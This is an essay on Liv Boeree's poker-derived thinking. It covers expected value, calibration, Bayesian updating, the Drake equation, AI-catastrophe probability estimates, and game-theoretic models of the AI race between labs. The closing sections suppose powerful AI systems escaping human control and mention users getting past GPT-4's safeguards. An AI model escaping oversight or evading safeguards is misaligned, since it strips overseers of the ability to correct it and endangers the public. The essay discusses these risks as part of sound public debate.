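# Liv Boeree on poker, game theory and probabilistic thinking about AI risk

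## From professional poker to AI risk: luck, skill and expected value

Liv Boeree (born 1984) is a British science communicator and former professional poker player who speaks and writes about game theory, technology and risk. She argues that poker trains people to decide well under uncertainty, and that the same habits help with dangers that have no known odds. These include the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), from misuse to the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

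Boeree took a first-class degree in physics with astrophysics at the University of Manchester and planned to go into research. In 2005, aged 21 and short of money, she applied to a television show that turned out to be a contest among five poker beginners for £100,000. One of the coaches was Annie Duke, an American poker professional who later wrote a bestselling book on decisions. Boeree told Ferriss in *Liv Boeree, Poker and Life*, a 2022 podcast interview, that she led going into the final but lost it after misreading the cards on the table. She turned fully professional in late 2008. In April 2010 she won €1.25 million in the European Poker Tour's main event in Sanremo. She had got in through a €500 qualifying tournament because she could not afford the €5,000 entry.

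In 2014 Boeree co-founded Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which asks poker players to pledge a share of their income to charity. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that applies the scientific method to giving so that donations achieve as much as possible, as Boeree explains in *To Be a Better Philanthropist, Think Like a Poker Player*. She has publicly voiced concern about AI since 2015. She left professional poker in November 2019 and now hosts the Win-Win podcast. According to IAI's *Liv Boeree* profile, she is also an ambassador for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on global catastrophic risks.

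### Hidden cards and the $50 call

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with everyone else. The best five-card hand wins, unless everyone else gives up first. Poker players, unlike chess players, can't see the whole position. Boeree told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast Mindscape in 2018 that this is why they need to use probabilities. Even with all five shared cards showing, an opponent could still hold any of 990 two-card combinations. Earlier bets make some of these more likely than others but rarely reveal the exact hand.

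The player also can't wait for better information. When an opponent bets, the player must call (match the bet), raise or fold, and folding gives up the pot. So the player needs a way to compare these choices while the facts are still hidden.

Expected value is that way. It is the average result of a choice: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then add up. Suppose the pot holds $100 and the last opponent bets $50 after the final card. A call costs $50. If it wins, the caller collects the $100 and the opponent's $50, a gain of $150. If p is the chance of winning, then

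expected value of calling = p × $150 − (1 − p) × $50 = $200p − $50.

The result is zero when p is 25%, so a caller who wins more than a quarter of the time makes money. At 30% the call gains $10 on average, because ten such hands bring three wins of $150 and seven losses of $50, for a net gain of $100. At 20% it loses $10 on average. Folding counts as zero because the money the player put in earlier already belongs to the pot and no longer affects the choice.

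Players usually do this calculation using "pot odds", the ratio of the pot to the cost of a call. Boeree gave Ferriss the example of a player who needs one more card of a suit to complete a flush. Nine cards would complete it, "say out of 36", so the chance is 25%, and the pot pays five to one. Each dollar risked then returns an average profit of 50 cents. Boeree used 36 to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real hold'em hand with one card to come, the player has seen six cards and 46 remain, so the chance is just under 20% and the average profit about 17 cents. Calling is still right, but it is worth only about a third as much. Although the formula is exact, players have to estimate the numbers they put into it, and an error of a few percentage points can matter a great deal.

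### Thinking in bets

The $50 call is a good decision with a 30% chance of winning, even though it loses seven times out of ten. Someone who saw only one of those losses might think the player blundered. With a 20% chance, the call is a mistake, but it still wins one time in five, and a win makes it look courageous.

Thinking in bets means treating a decision as a wager on an uncertain future and judging it by the odds at the time, not by how it turned out. The phrase comes from *Thinking in Bets*, by Boeree's former coach (Duke, 2018), which uses the poker players' word "resulting" for the opposite habit of judging a decision by its outcome. Duke's main example is from American football. In the closing seconds of the 2015 Super Bowl, the Seattle Seahawks were four points behind and one yard from the score that would have put them ahead. Their coach, Pete Carroll, called for a pass instead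 of the expected run. The other team intercepted it and won, and newspapers called it the worst play in Super Bowl history. But defenders had intercepted about 2% of passes from that position over the previous fifteen seasons, and a pass that fell to the ground would have left Seattle time for two more attempts.

Duke concludes that Carroll made a good decision and got a bad result. The 2% figure does not prove this by itself, because the quality of the decision depends on whether passing first gave a better overall chance of scoring than running first. For that comparison, Duke relies on two analysts who defended the call on grounds of clock management. The critics had not made the comparison either, and used the interception as their evidence.

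A player who blames every loss on bad luck never has to learn anything, so thinking in bets only works as a discipline if players apply it to wins as well. Duke had studied cognitive psychology and knew the research on this before she started playing poker, but it did not protect her. In Conversations with Tyler's *Annie Duke on Poker, Probabilities, and How We Make Decisions* (2020), she described how easy it was to credit wins to great decisions and blame losses on misfortune.

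### The first lesson: how much of it was luck?

Boeree made that point about herself in her 2018 TED talk. The first of its three lessons is about luck (the others are about putting numbers on beliefs and the limits of intuition), and her example is her win at Sanremo. She had been playing full-time for about a year when she won, and according to the transcript at HOPE English she "assumed I must be rather brilliant". She studied less, took more risks and entered the biggest tournaments she could find against the best players in the world. Her profits then fell for a long time before she accepted that she had overestimated her skill.

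During the filming of the 2005 show, she had already won a £5 tournament against about 120 players at a London card club and gone home convinced that she must be the best in the world. She told Ferriss that the win gave her the confidence to keep playing, but also misled her about how much luck was involved.

One tournament reveals little about a player's skill, as a rough calculation shows. The Sanremo event had more than 1,200 entrants. If all were equally good, each would win about once in 1,200 attempts. A player three times as likely to win as the average, which is a very large advantage, would still win only about once in 400. After 100 such tournaments, about 78% of players that good would have no victory. Boeree similarly estimated on Mindscape that the worst players can vastly outperform the best over 10 or even 100 tournaments.

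Her later results are another example. By August 2025 she had won about $6.67 million in live tournaments, before subtracting entry fees. Roughly two-thirds of that came from two events. She won about $1.7 million at Sanremo and $2.8 million for finishing fourth in the Bahamas in December 2024, five years after she had stopped playing for a living.

In the TED talk, Boeree compared her younger self to the cryptocurrency investors of 2017, when prices were rising fast and a growing number of people called themselves specialists. In a market rising that quickly, even the worst strategies make a profit, and it is easy to feel like a genius. The comparison is apt, but a poker player's luck changes from hand to hand and tends to even out, while the investors all benefited from the same rise in the market. A hundred profitable trades that year were therefore much closer to one observation than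 to a hundred, and more trades would not have shown the investors whether they were any good. They could have found out by comparing their returns with those of people who had simply bought and held, or by trading through a year in which prices fell.

### Ten hands and ten thousand

When hands are separate trials, we can calculate how playing more of them affects the better player's chance of finishing ahead. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2022, Boeree estimated that she might finish ahead of Fridman, a novice, 52 or 53% of the time over 10 hands and 98 or 99% of the time over 10,000.

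Those figures sound like two separate guesses, but they roughly fit a single rule. Suppose the better player gains a small average amount, m, on each hand, while the typical swing on a hand (the standard deviation) is s. After n independent hands the expected profit is n × m. The swings partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of n, to s × √n. The better player's edge, measured against the luck, is therefore

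(n × m) / (s × √n) = √n × (m / s).

Going from 10 hands to 10,000 multiplies the number of hands by 1,000 and the edge by √1,000, or about 32. The bell curve converts the edge into a chance of being ahead. Starting from each of Boeree's two figures for 10 hands gives:

| Hands played | Starting from 52% | Starting from 53% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 56% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 77% |
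| 10,000 | 94% | 99% |

The upper figure matches her estimate and the lower one falls a little short. To reach 98 or 99% over 10,000 hands, she would need between 52.6 and 52.9% over ten hands, so her off-the-cuff numbers are as close as anyone could expect. The bell curve is a crude fit for ten hands, where one big pot can decide the result. Still, the calculation shows that a very small advantage can be nearly decisive over 10,000 hands. On these figures, Boeree's average gain per hand is only about 2% of the typical swing.

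Boeree gave Ferriss a similar estimate for a match between him and the investor Jason Calacanis, a good amateur. Ten hands would be close to a coin toss. Over 1,000 hands, she first gave Ferriss a 45% chance if he knew only the rules, then lowered it to 35 or 37%. That is higher than the 23 to 31% the table implies for a novice against Boeree, as expected, because Calacanis is a weaker player than she is.

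The edge between strong players is smaller, and halving the edge quadruples the number of hands needed to detect it. In a 2015 experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, four leading professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against a program named Claudico and finished $732,713 ahead in chips. Spice and Watts (2015) reported in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* that even this lead fell just short of statistical significance. The organisers and the professionals raised the number of hands by half for the rematch, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Upping the Ante*.

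Professional poker players also depend on this luck for their income. Boeree told Fridman that hardly anyone makes a living playing chess against strangers for money, because the weaker player soon realizes they are outmatched. In poker, the weaker player wins often enough to come back.

### From winnings to charity, and to AI

Boeree moved from poker to AI by way of charity. In an interview carried by Giving Compass, she said that the effective altruists she met were scientists who insisted on numbers and data, and that "mathematics still applies to altruism and doing good". Poker players already compared choices by expected value, and REG asked them to do the same with donations, counting lives saved or suffering prevented instead of dollars.

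In *The poker pro who wants to save the world*, an interview with Zhang (2016), Boeree argued that the analogy with poker fails on risk, because donors have less reason than players to avoid it and should give everything to the single charity with the highest expected impact. A player who stakes a whole bankroll on one favourable bet may go broke and miss every good bet afterwards. If a donor instead chooses between a charity certain to help 100 people and one with a one-in-five chance of helping 1,000, the second helps 200 on average, and if it fails, other donors and charities carry on. The argument is strongest for small donors, because a very large gift can exhaust a charity's best uses for money, and spreading it then does more good. The argument also assumes that the donor can tell which charity has the highest expected impact, and this is much harder to judge for a speculative research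 programme than for a flush draw.

AI safety was one of the speculative causes. REG funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, alongside malaria and animal welfare charities. In August 2015 Boeree spoke at the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's offices in California about REG and the difficulty of bringing these ideas to poker players. From that year on she publicly warned about possible risks from AI and supported research on developing it safely. In March 2017 the poker site PokerStrategy ran an item headlined "Liv Boeree on the dangers of Artificial Intelligence".

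That winter Libratus, the successor to the poker AI Claudico, won the rematch against top professionals. *Libratus* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) presents the program as the first AI to defeat such players at two-player no-limit hold'em. Boeree's response was partly hopeful. In CNN's short film *All-in on AI* (2017), she took the victory as a starting point for imagining how AI running on supercomputers could help solve humanity's problems.

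## Stating beliefs as numbers and revising them

The formula for the $50 call needs a number for p, and "probably" is too vague to supply one. The second lesson of Boeree's 2018 TED talk is that people should put numbers on their beliefs outside poker as well. When someone asks whether she is coming out that evening, she now says "60 percent" instead of "probably".

Her evidence was a poll she ran on Twitter asking what people understood by "probably". The answers varied so much that she called the word "absolutely useless at actually conveying any real information", according to HOPE English. That goes too far, since hardly anyone says "probably" about a 5% chance. But the vagueness matters when a decision depends on a threshold within the range of meanings. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled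 in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The $50 call breaks even at 25%, so a player would fold at 20% and call at 80%.

People can also learn about their own beliefs by putting a number on them. Boeree told Sean Carroll that her partner, another poker player, once asked how likely they were to be together in three years. Both said a little over 90%. She argued that someone who privately thinks 60% but hears themselves say 90% has learned that something is wrong. Carroll pointed out that a bad answer could itself change the probability, and she agreed. She had made a related point at TEDxManchester that February, saying "we can control the likelihoods of the paths we want", as Card Player's *Poker Pro Liv Boeree’s TED Talk* reported. In poker, by contrast, what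 a player says about a flush draw doesn't change its chance of arriving.

Someone who states a belief as a number can seem to know more than they do. Carroll remembered the poker player Phil Laak announcing an 83% chance of needing the bathroom before a film ended. Boeree thought that Laak was good at such estimates but that the last digit was a joke.

### What a 12% chance feels like

Stated probabilities help only if they are roughly right. Calibration measures how well they match results. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single event can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. Calibration also isn't enough by itself. Someone who gives each of two equal players a 50% chance in every hand is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help a player decide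 whether to call.

The Brier score, a standard measure, covers both faults. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Lower scores are better. The first term on the right is uncertainty that the forecaster can't remove, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the odds. This penalty is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

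People learn calibration by repeatedly making forecasts and seeing the results soon afterwards. Weather forecasters work this way and are well calibrated. People without such practice are overconfident in most laboratory tasks.

Poker seems to offer the same training. Boeree told Carroll that she doesn't get excited when she has a 12% chance of winning a big pot, that at 1% she is only annoyed at having got her money in so badly, and that at 50% her heart races. Players learn what these probabilities mean, she said, "because we've just seen these situations so many times over". She conceded that she was not as well calibrated outside poker, for example about her chance of catching a flight.

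When players have bet everything and turned their cards face up, anyone can calculate the odds exactly, so Boeree's example shows only that she has learned what a known 12% chance feels like. AI risk calls for the harder skill of judging an unknown probability.

Poker players do have some skill at estimating probabilities. Liley and Rakow (2010), in *Probability estimation in poker*, asked 69 moderately experienced players to estimate, early in a hand, their chance of ending up with the best cards. For more than five-sixths of them, the correlation between estimates and true probabilities was above 0.8. A high correlation doesn't show that a player is well calibrated, since someone who overstated every chance by ten percentage points would still have a correlation of 1. These players did slightly overestimate their chances, mostly when the true figure was below 70%. They gave a little too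 much weight to their own two cards and too little to the number of opponents.

It is less clear whether experience produces the skill. Linnet, Gebauer and colleagues (2010) found in *Experienced poker players differ from inexperienced poker players in estimation bias* that experienced players misjudged the odds less than beginners, though they still overrated the hands they chose to play. But the study compared only five experienced players, all men, with four beginners, all women, so it can't separate the effect of experience from other differences between the groups. People who judge odds well may also be more likely to keep playing.

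Bridge gives a larger test. After the bidding, one player must win a set number of rounds to make the contract. In a 1987 study, the psychologist Gideon Keren found that expert players' forecasts of whether the contract would be made came very close to the actual results, while less experienced players were overconfident. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the design at amateur tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 forecasts from 190 players. Players made about 40% of the contracts that forecasters had thought impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of those thought certain or nearly so. Paying for accuracy made no difference, although the prizes were small and went to only three players.

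These amateurs were playing a familiar game and saw the result of every deal within minutes, but they normally had no stated forecast to compare with it. Krawczyk and Wilamowski note that bridge players rarely make such forecasts explicit. This may be the best argument for Boeree's habit of speaking in numbers, because without them people can get years of feedback and learn little from it. None of these studies tested whether people who judge odds well at cards also do so on other subjects, and Boeree's remark about flights suggests that the skill carries over only in part.

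### Revising a number

When Boeree joins a tournament table, she makes rough guesses about the strangers there based on their age, clothes, posture and apparent confidence. She told Carroll that she tries to let these first impressions affect her play only a little. After 20 or 30 hands she has better evidence. If a timid-looking man has raised every hand, she becomes much more inclined to think he is aggressive.

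The first guess is a prior, the probability given to a claim before new evidence arrives. Updating means changing that probability according to the strength of the evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an opponent holds an ace, and that this opponent bets big 80% of the time with an ace and 30% of the time without one. If the opponent bets big, the probability of an ace rises to 40%.

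Picture 100 such hands. The opponent has an ace in 20 of them and bets big in 16 of those. In the other 80 there is no ace, but the opponent still bets big in 24. That makes 40 big bets, 16 of them with an ace:

probability of an ace after a big bet = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%.

The bet doubles the probability that the opponent has an ace, but they still probably don't have one. Many players would assume that because the opponent bets big with an ace, a big bet means an ace, forgetting how many more hands there are without one. A check is also evidence, and lowers the chance of an ace to 4 in 60, or about 7%.

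The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of an ace start at 1 to 4. A big bet is about 2.7 times as likely with an ace as without one (0.80 / 0.30), and multiplying the odds by this "likelihood ratio" gives 2 to 3, which is 40% again. The answer also depends on how the opponent is assumed to play. If they make a big bet half the time when they have no ace, the ratio drops to 1.6 and the probability of an ace to 29%.

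Boeree's 30 hands can be very strong evidence. If a typical player enters a quarter of all hands and a cautious one enters a tenth, the typical player would fold 30 in a row about once in 5,600 tries and the cautious one about once in 24, so the streak is more than 200 times as likely from the cautious player. Even if Boeree initially put only a 20% probability on someone being cautious, 30 straight folds would raise it to about 98%. Folds are better evidence than tournament results because they show the player's choices directly.

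She doesn't do this arithmetic during a hand. "I don't have likelihood ratios and so on in my head," she told Carroll. But she believes that brains unconsciously do something like this arithmetic.

### How far to trust the gut

In her third TED lesson, Boeree warned about intuition. She mocked inspirational slogans about trusting your soul, and said that the best poker players now rely on slow, careful analysis. In her view, gut feeling works best where people have a lot of experience, such as sensing that a friend is angry or judging a parking space, but it has no data to draw on when they choose a career or a spouse. Slow analysis also lacks data when a decision has no precedent, although other people can at least check it for mistakes.

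She also gives some weight to intuition. She told Carroll that if she were training a player, she would put about 90% of the effort into the mathematics and add reading people on top. If theory recommends calling 40% of the time, but something about the opponent suggests that they bluff less than theory assumes, she might call 35% of the time instead, adjusting only as far as she trusts the hunch. These percentages are how often she calls, not the chance that the opponent is bluffing.

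She told Ferriss about an experience that tested these habits further. A few years before the 2022 interview, she began to hear a low hum in one ear, and men's voices became unbearably distorted. Doctors found hearing loss and thought she had Ménière's disease, which they told her was incurable. About three months later, at the Burning Man festival, an acquaintance who practised "energy healing" held a hand over the ear, sucked air from it for several minutes and collapsed in tears. The healer told her the symptoms would last a couple more weeks and then stop. They did, and they had not returned by the time of the interview.

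Boeree said that her old sceptical self would have put the chance that energy healing is real at zero, then corrected this to one in a million. The correction matters because no evidence can move a prior of exactly zero. Her later estimate was at least one in 100. She still thought a conventional explanation was more likely, and said she would need significantly more data to give up the current scientific picture.

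Raising the probability that energy healing works from one in a million to one in 100 multiplies the odds by about 10,000. For the recovery alone to justify this, it would have to be 10,000 times as likely if energy healing works as if it doesn't. Even if the treatment always worked, the chance of getting better around then for any other reason would have to be at most one in 10,000. That is hard to believe when the symptoms had already come and gone before and the diagnosis was only probable. If the chance of recovering for other reasons were one in 20, the recovery would raise the odds at most twentyfold, to about one in 50,000.

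Boeree's other, smaller experiences of this kind are also evidence, provided she counts the occasions when nothing happened. The same applies to a second story she told Ferriss, in which an inner voice told her before the first hand at Sanremo that she would win. She mentioned the feeling to a friend on the second day, so she probably did not invent it after winning. But some of the other 1,200 entrants may have felt just as certain and lost, and people who lost are not interviewed about such feelings.

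A better defence of her one in 100 is that she may have concluded her original one in a million was far too confident. That would be a reasonable correction, but it is a change of prior, so the recovery itself would explain much less of the increase. In practice she stayed cautious. She did not take up healing, and said she ought to try to recreate the experience as a test, though she had not done so.

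### One best guess or a range

A wrong prior is a bigger danger when several uncertain numbers go into one calculation. Boeree wrote about a case of this in a July 2018 Vox article, reposted by The NewsTalkers as *Why haven't we found aliens yet?*. The article is about the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the huge number of stars and the lack of any sign of other civilizations. Estimates of how many civilizations there should be usually rely on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilization stays detectable. Astronomers know the rate of star formation fairly well, but nobody knows how often life begins.

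Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from putting one best guess in for each factor, as if it were certain. They illustrate this with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars, in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, and nine of those multiply to one in a billion. The galaxy should then hold 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it holds none is

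(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its whole range many times, the galaxy came out empty in 21.45% of the draws, so an empty sky would not be astonishing.

Both methods give the same average of 100 civilizations. In the second, a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls the average up, while the median is only about nine. A correct expected value can give almost no information about how likely the extreme cases are. For example, if a galaxy is equally likely to hold 200 civilizations or none, the average is 100 and the chance that it is empty is 50%.

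The uncertainty is far wider in the real Drake equation. Sandberg and colleagues put it at 200 orders of magnitude or more for the origin of life. They then updated on the fact that nobody has detected an alien civilization. Boeree reported the result as a 53 to 99.6% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 39 to 85% chance that it is alone in the observable universe.

The answer depends heavily on the ranges. If each of the nine factors in the invented galaxy ran from 0.05 to 0.15, the best guess for each would still be 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy would be well under 1%. Critics of the paper have shown that other plausible choices for the real equation bring the paradox back. People using the method have to say how unsure they are, and they can be overconfident in that judgment too.

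It also applies less directly to AI than it may seem. Some arguments for AI catastrophe multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, such as developers building very capable systems and people then losing control of them. For a single event, replacing best guesses with ranges leaves the final probability unchanged, as long as the best guesses are averages and the uncertainties are independent. The final probability changes when the steps share a cause. If two steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if a shared cause means they always happen together.

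### Putting a number on AI catastrophe

Boeree ended her article by arguing that if humanity may be the only civilization, it has all the more reason to survive, and she cited specialists' estimates of a 5 to 19% chance of extinction this century. She gave Carroll a range of 2 to 20%. Both ranges are other people's estimates and cover extinction from all causes. The term for AI alone is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though definitions and time spans vary. No p(doom) of Boeree's own was found.

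Experts disagree widely. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the median doubled when the wording changed, which suggests that many of the answers were not firmly held.

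In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants could argue with one another for months. By the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, was 0.38%. Both figures are now several years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

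The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. AI extinction has no past cases and no accepted theory for calculating its probability, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody has a track record of judging events like this one. Success on ordinary questions is little help, because mistakes about small probabilities barely affect a forecaster's score. Under the Brier score, saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01 to the average penalty. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.01%, a hundredfold exaggeration, adds only about 0.0001, so a superforecaster could make that mistake for years without anyone noticing.

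The usual reply is that every decision implies some probability. A player who folds to the $50 bet is acting as if the chance of winning is below 25%, whether or not they name a figure. A government that rejects a costly precaution is likewise acting as if the danger is too small to justify it, and saying so openly lets others challenge the assumption. The reply is right, but a decision implies only a rough bound rather than a specific figure like a p(doom), since the player would fold at either 24% or 2%. Many policies need only a rough bound, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the reply and still object to laws that depend on the difference between 1% and 10%.

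Near-term forecasts can at least be scored. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the early predictions from its tournament and found that participants had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI experts had put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated AI performance on several standard tests, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

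The experts came closer on AI progress and were also the more worried group. Across the tournament, however, the institute found no clear link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk, so the experts' better forecasts give little reason to trust their p(doom) more. How much the missed forecasts should change anyone's p(doom) depends on why it was low. People who gave AI catastrophe a small chance because they expected slow progress should now raise it, but an Olympiad medal is little new evidence for those who expected fast progress and trusted people to keep the systems under control.

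## Game theory at the poker table and in the AI race

The bluffing example in the last section treated the opponent's habits as fixed, but real opponents adjust. If they notice that someone folds to every big bet, they will bet big more often. Game theory studies decisions like these, where the best choice depends on what other people choose.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Boeree explained the central idea of game theory through rock-paper-scissors. She asked Fridman how he would play ten rounds for all his money against someone he knew nothing about, and he said he would be as random as possible. Boeree agreed that he should throw each option a third of the time, ideally using a die. The other player will then win as often as they lose on average, whatever they do. If both players use this strategy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can do better by changing only their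 own strategy.

A player who throws at random can't be exploited, but also can't profit from an opponent's mistakes. Suppose the opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The random player still breaks even. Someone who always threw paper would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, for a profit of 25 stakes per 100 rounds. But an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors and win every round, so Boeree's advice was to throw paper only "a bit more often".

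### How often to bluff

Game theory optimal play is poker played close to a Nash equilibrium, so that opponents cannot exploit it. Boeree calls it "loss minimization". In two-player poker, a perfect equilibrium player at least breaks even in the long run, before house fees. This isn't guaranteed with three or more players, because one opponent's mistake can benefit another at the equilibrium player's expense.

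Bluffing is part of this strategy. In *On Competition, Moloch Traps, and the A.I. Arms Race*, an interview with the cardiologist Eric Topol, Boeree explained that opponents have no reason to pay off someone who bets only with good hands, so players need to mix in the right proportion of bluffs.

A simplified case shows how to find the ratio. The pot holds $100, all the cards are out, and a player bets $100 with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent must risk $100 to win $200, the pot plus the bet. If b is the share of these bets that are bluffs, then

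expected value of calling = b × $200 − (1 − b) × $100 = $300b − $100.

This is zero when b is one third, so one bet in three should be a bluff. The opponent then does equally well by calling or folding. If they always fold, the bettor wins $100 each time. If they always call, three bets bring two wins of $200 and one loss of $100, an average of $100 per bet. The opponent could save money by always folding if the bettor bluffed less often, or profit by always calling if the bettor bluffed more often.

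When a player bets more, a larger share of those bets can be bluffs. That share is the bet divided by the sum of the pot and twice the bet, which is 25% for a $50 bet into this $100 pot and 46% for a $600 bet. Libratus, the program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet six times the pot. In *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, a 2023 Hear This Idea interview, Boeree recalled that this confused its human opponents, who rarely saw bets of more than twice the pot.

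A good player departs from the ratio when an opponent makes mistakes. Against someone who calls every bet, the player should stop bluffing. Two strong hands then win $200 each and the worthless hand loses nothing more, for a total of $400 instead of $300. If the opponent notices and starts folding, the player has to start bluffing again.

Professionals learn these ratios from programs called solvers. A player enters a situation, and the solver plays billions of hands against itself until it settles on how often to bet, call or fold. Boeree said a simulation took about eight hours in 2015 or 2016 but less than a minute by 2023. Because an online opponent could now consult a solver during a hand, she no longer recommends poker as a profession.

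### Why the poker mindset is wrong for building AI

Boeree told Topol that winning at poker takes a cutthroat attitude, "almost bordering on psychopathic". She thinks that attitude is useful in a game with clear boundaries, where everyone has chosen to play and the game does little harm to outsiders. Building very powerful AI meets none of these conditions. Nobody knows whether people will be able to control it, and the public would bear much of the risk without having agreed to it. (The transcript is dated 8 January 2023, but she and Topol discuss Sam Altman's brief removal as head of OpenAI in November 2023, so the interview is from January 2024.)

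In her 2023 TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, Boeree quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, without naming him. He had said of Google, "I want people to know we made them dance", and the boast reminded her of herself in her early twenties. Nadella was talking about competition in internet search, and one boast is little evidence of how carefully Microsoft tests its systems. But Boeree's main argument doesn't depend on it, because she thinks even "perfectly enlightened" leaders would be under pressure to rush.

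She calls this kind of situation a Moloch trap, a competition in which each party's incentives lead to a result that is worse for all. Moloch is a god in the Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed children, in Boeree's telling to gain military power. She took the metaphor from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. One of her examples is a concert where the front rows stand up to see better. Everyone behind them has to stand too, and soon the whole crowd has tired legs and no better view. No one can fix the problem by sitting down alone, so the crowd is stuck in a Nash equilibrium that is bad for everyone.

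Two-player poker can't trap its players in this way because it is a zero-sum game. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so no outcome is worse for both than another. In the AI race, both sides can lose. This table shows a simple version of the race with two labs and invented payoffs. Each cell lists Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
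| Lab A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Lab A therefore does better by rushing either way, and so does Lab B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

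In the TED talk, Boeree described a chief executive who trusts their own team to build AI safely but fears that a less careful rival will get there first. That executive speeds up at the expense of safety testing. There are signs of the same pressure in security. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo reported that security experts at major labs assume Chinese spies could already take whatever they wanted. Measures that might stop the spies would slow the labs down against competitors. His account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the incentives Boeree described.

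### The argument about speed

Boeree gave Topol a conditional argument about competition in AI:

1. If it were trivially easy to align powerful AI (make it do what people want) and avoid accidents, more competition would be good, because the benefits would arrive sooner.
2. If it is not trivially easy, or if such systems could easily fall into the wrong hands, more competition is bad, because it makes everything go faster in the wrong direction.
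3. No one knows how controllable such systems will be.
4. She has not seen a compelling argument that the current course is good enough for humanity.

She concludes that developers should not race ahead until they have strong proof that their systems will do what they want.

The first premise overstates the benefits of competition. An AI that did exactly what its user wanted would still help users with bad aims. Boeree made this point herself on Hear This Idea, with the example of drug dealers using AI to sell as much meth as possible.

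The second premise overstates the harm of competition. Airliners are hard to make safe, yet they became much safer while manufacturers competed. Speed does harm if safety work falls behind. Boeree expects that to happen, because safety checks are the "slow boring stuff" that a company in a hurry neglects. The economist Tyler Cowen gave a different reason for doubt on Boeree's podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, in January 2026. He argued that human institutions are the real bottleneck, so faster progress in the labs need not bring equally fast change outside them. His argument is less reassuring about a system that escapes human control, since such a system might change things before institutions adopt it.

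On the third premise, Boeree offered some evidence that control is not trivial. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within days. But those failures did little damage, and OpenAI could learn from them. That is a fair point in favour of rapid release, as long as the failures stay small.

For the fourth premise, Boeree applies the precautionary principle, under which people who build something that could endanger everyone should first show that it is safe. She still held this view in September 2025, when the notes to one of her episodes described the labs as "still a long way from proving" that superintelligent AI could be safely controlled. Delay also does harm, such as by postponing medical advances. The argument therefore supports slowing down only if going too fast would be the worse mistake, which depends on the stakes.

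### Can the labs change the game?

The table assumes that a lab gains most by rushing alone. A leader who thinks a rushed system would probably escape control should see it differently, because the winner would suffer too. Suppose the payoff for rushing alone is 2 instead of 4. If the other lab is careful, being careful is now the better choice, by 3 to 2. If the other lab rushes, rushing is still better, by 1 to 0. The game now has two Nash equilibria, one with both labs careful and one with both rushing. If q is the chance that the other lab is careful, then

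value of being careful = 3q, and value of rushing = 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q.

Being careful is better when q is above 50%. In this version the labs' problem is mistrust, because each would choose to be careful if it expected the other to do the same. Which version is more accurate depends partly on how dangerous AI is, so leaders who disagree about the danger may also disagree about which game they are playing.

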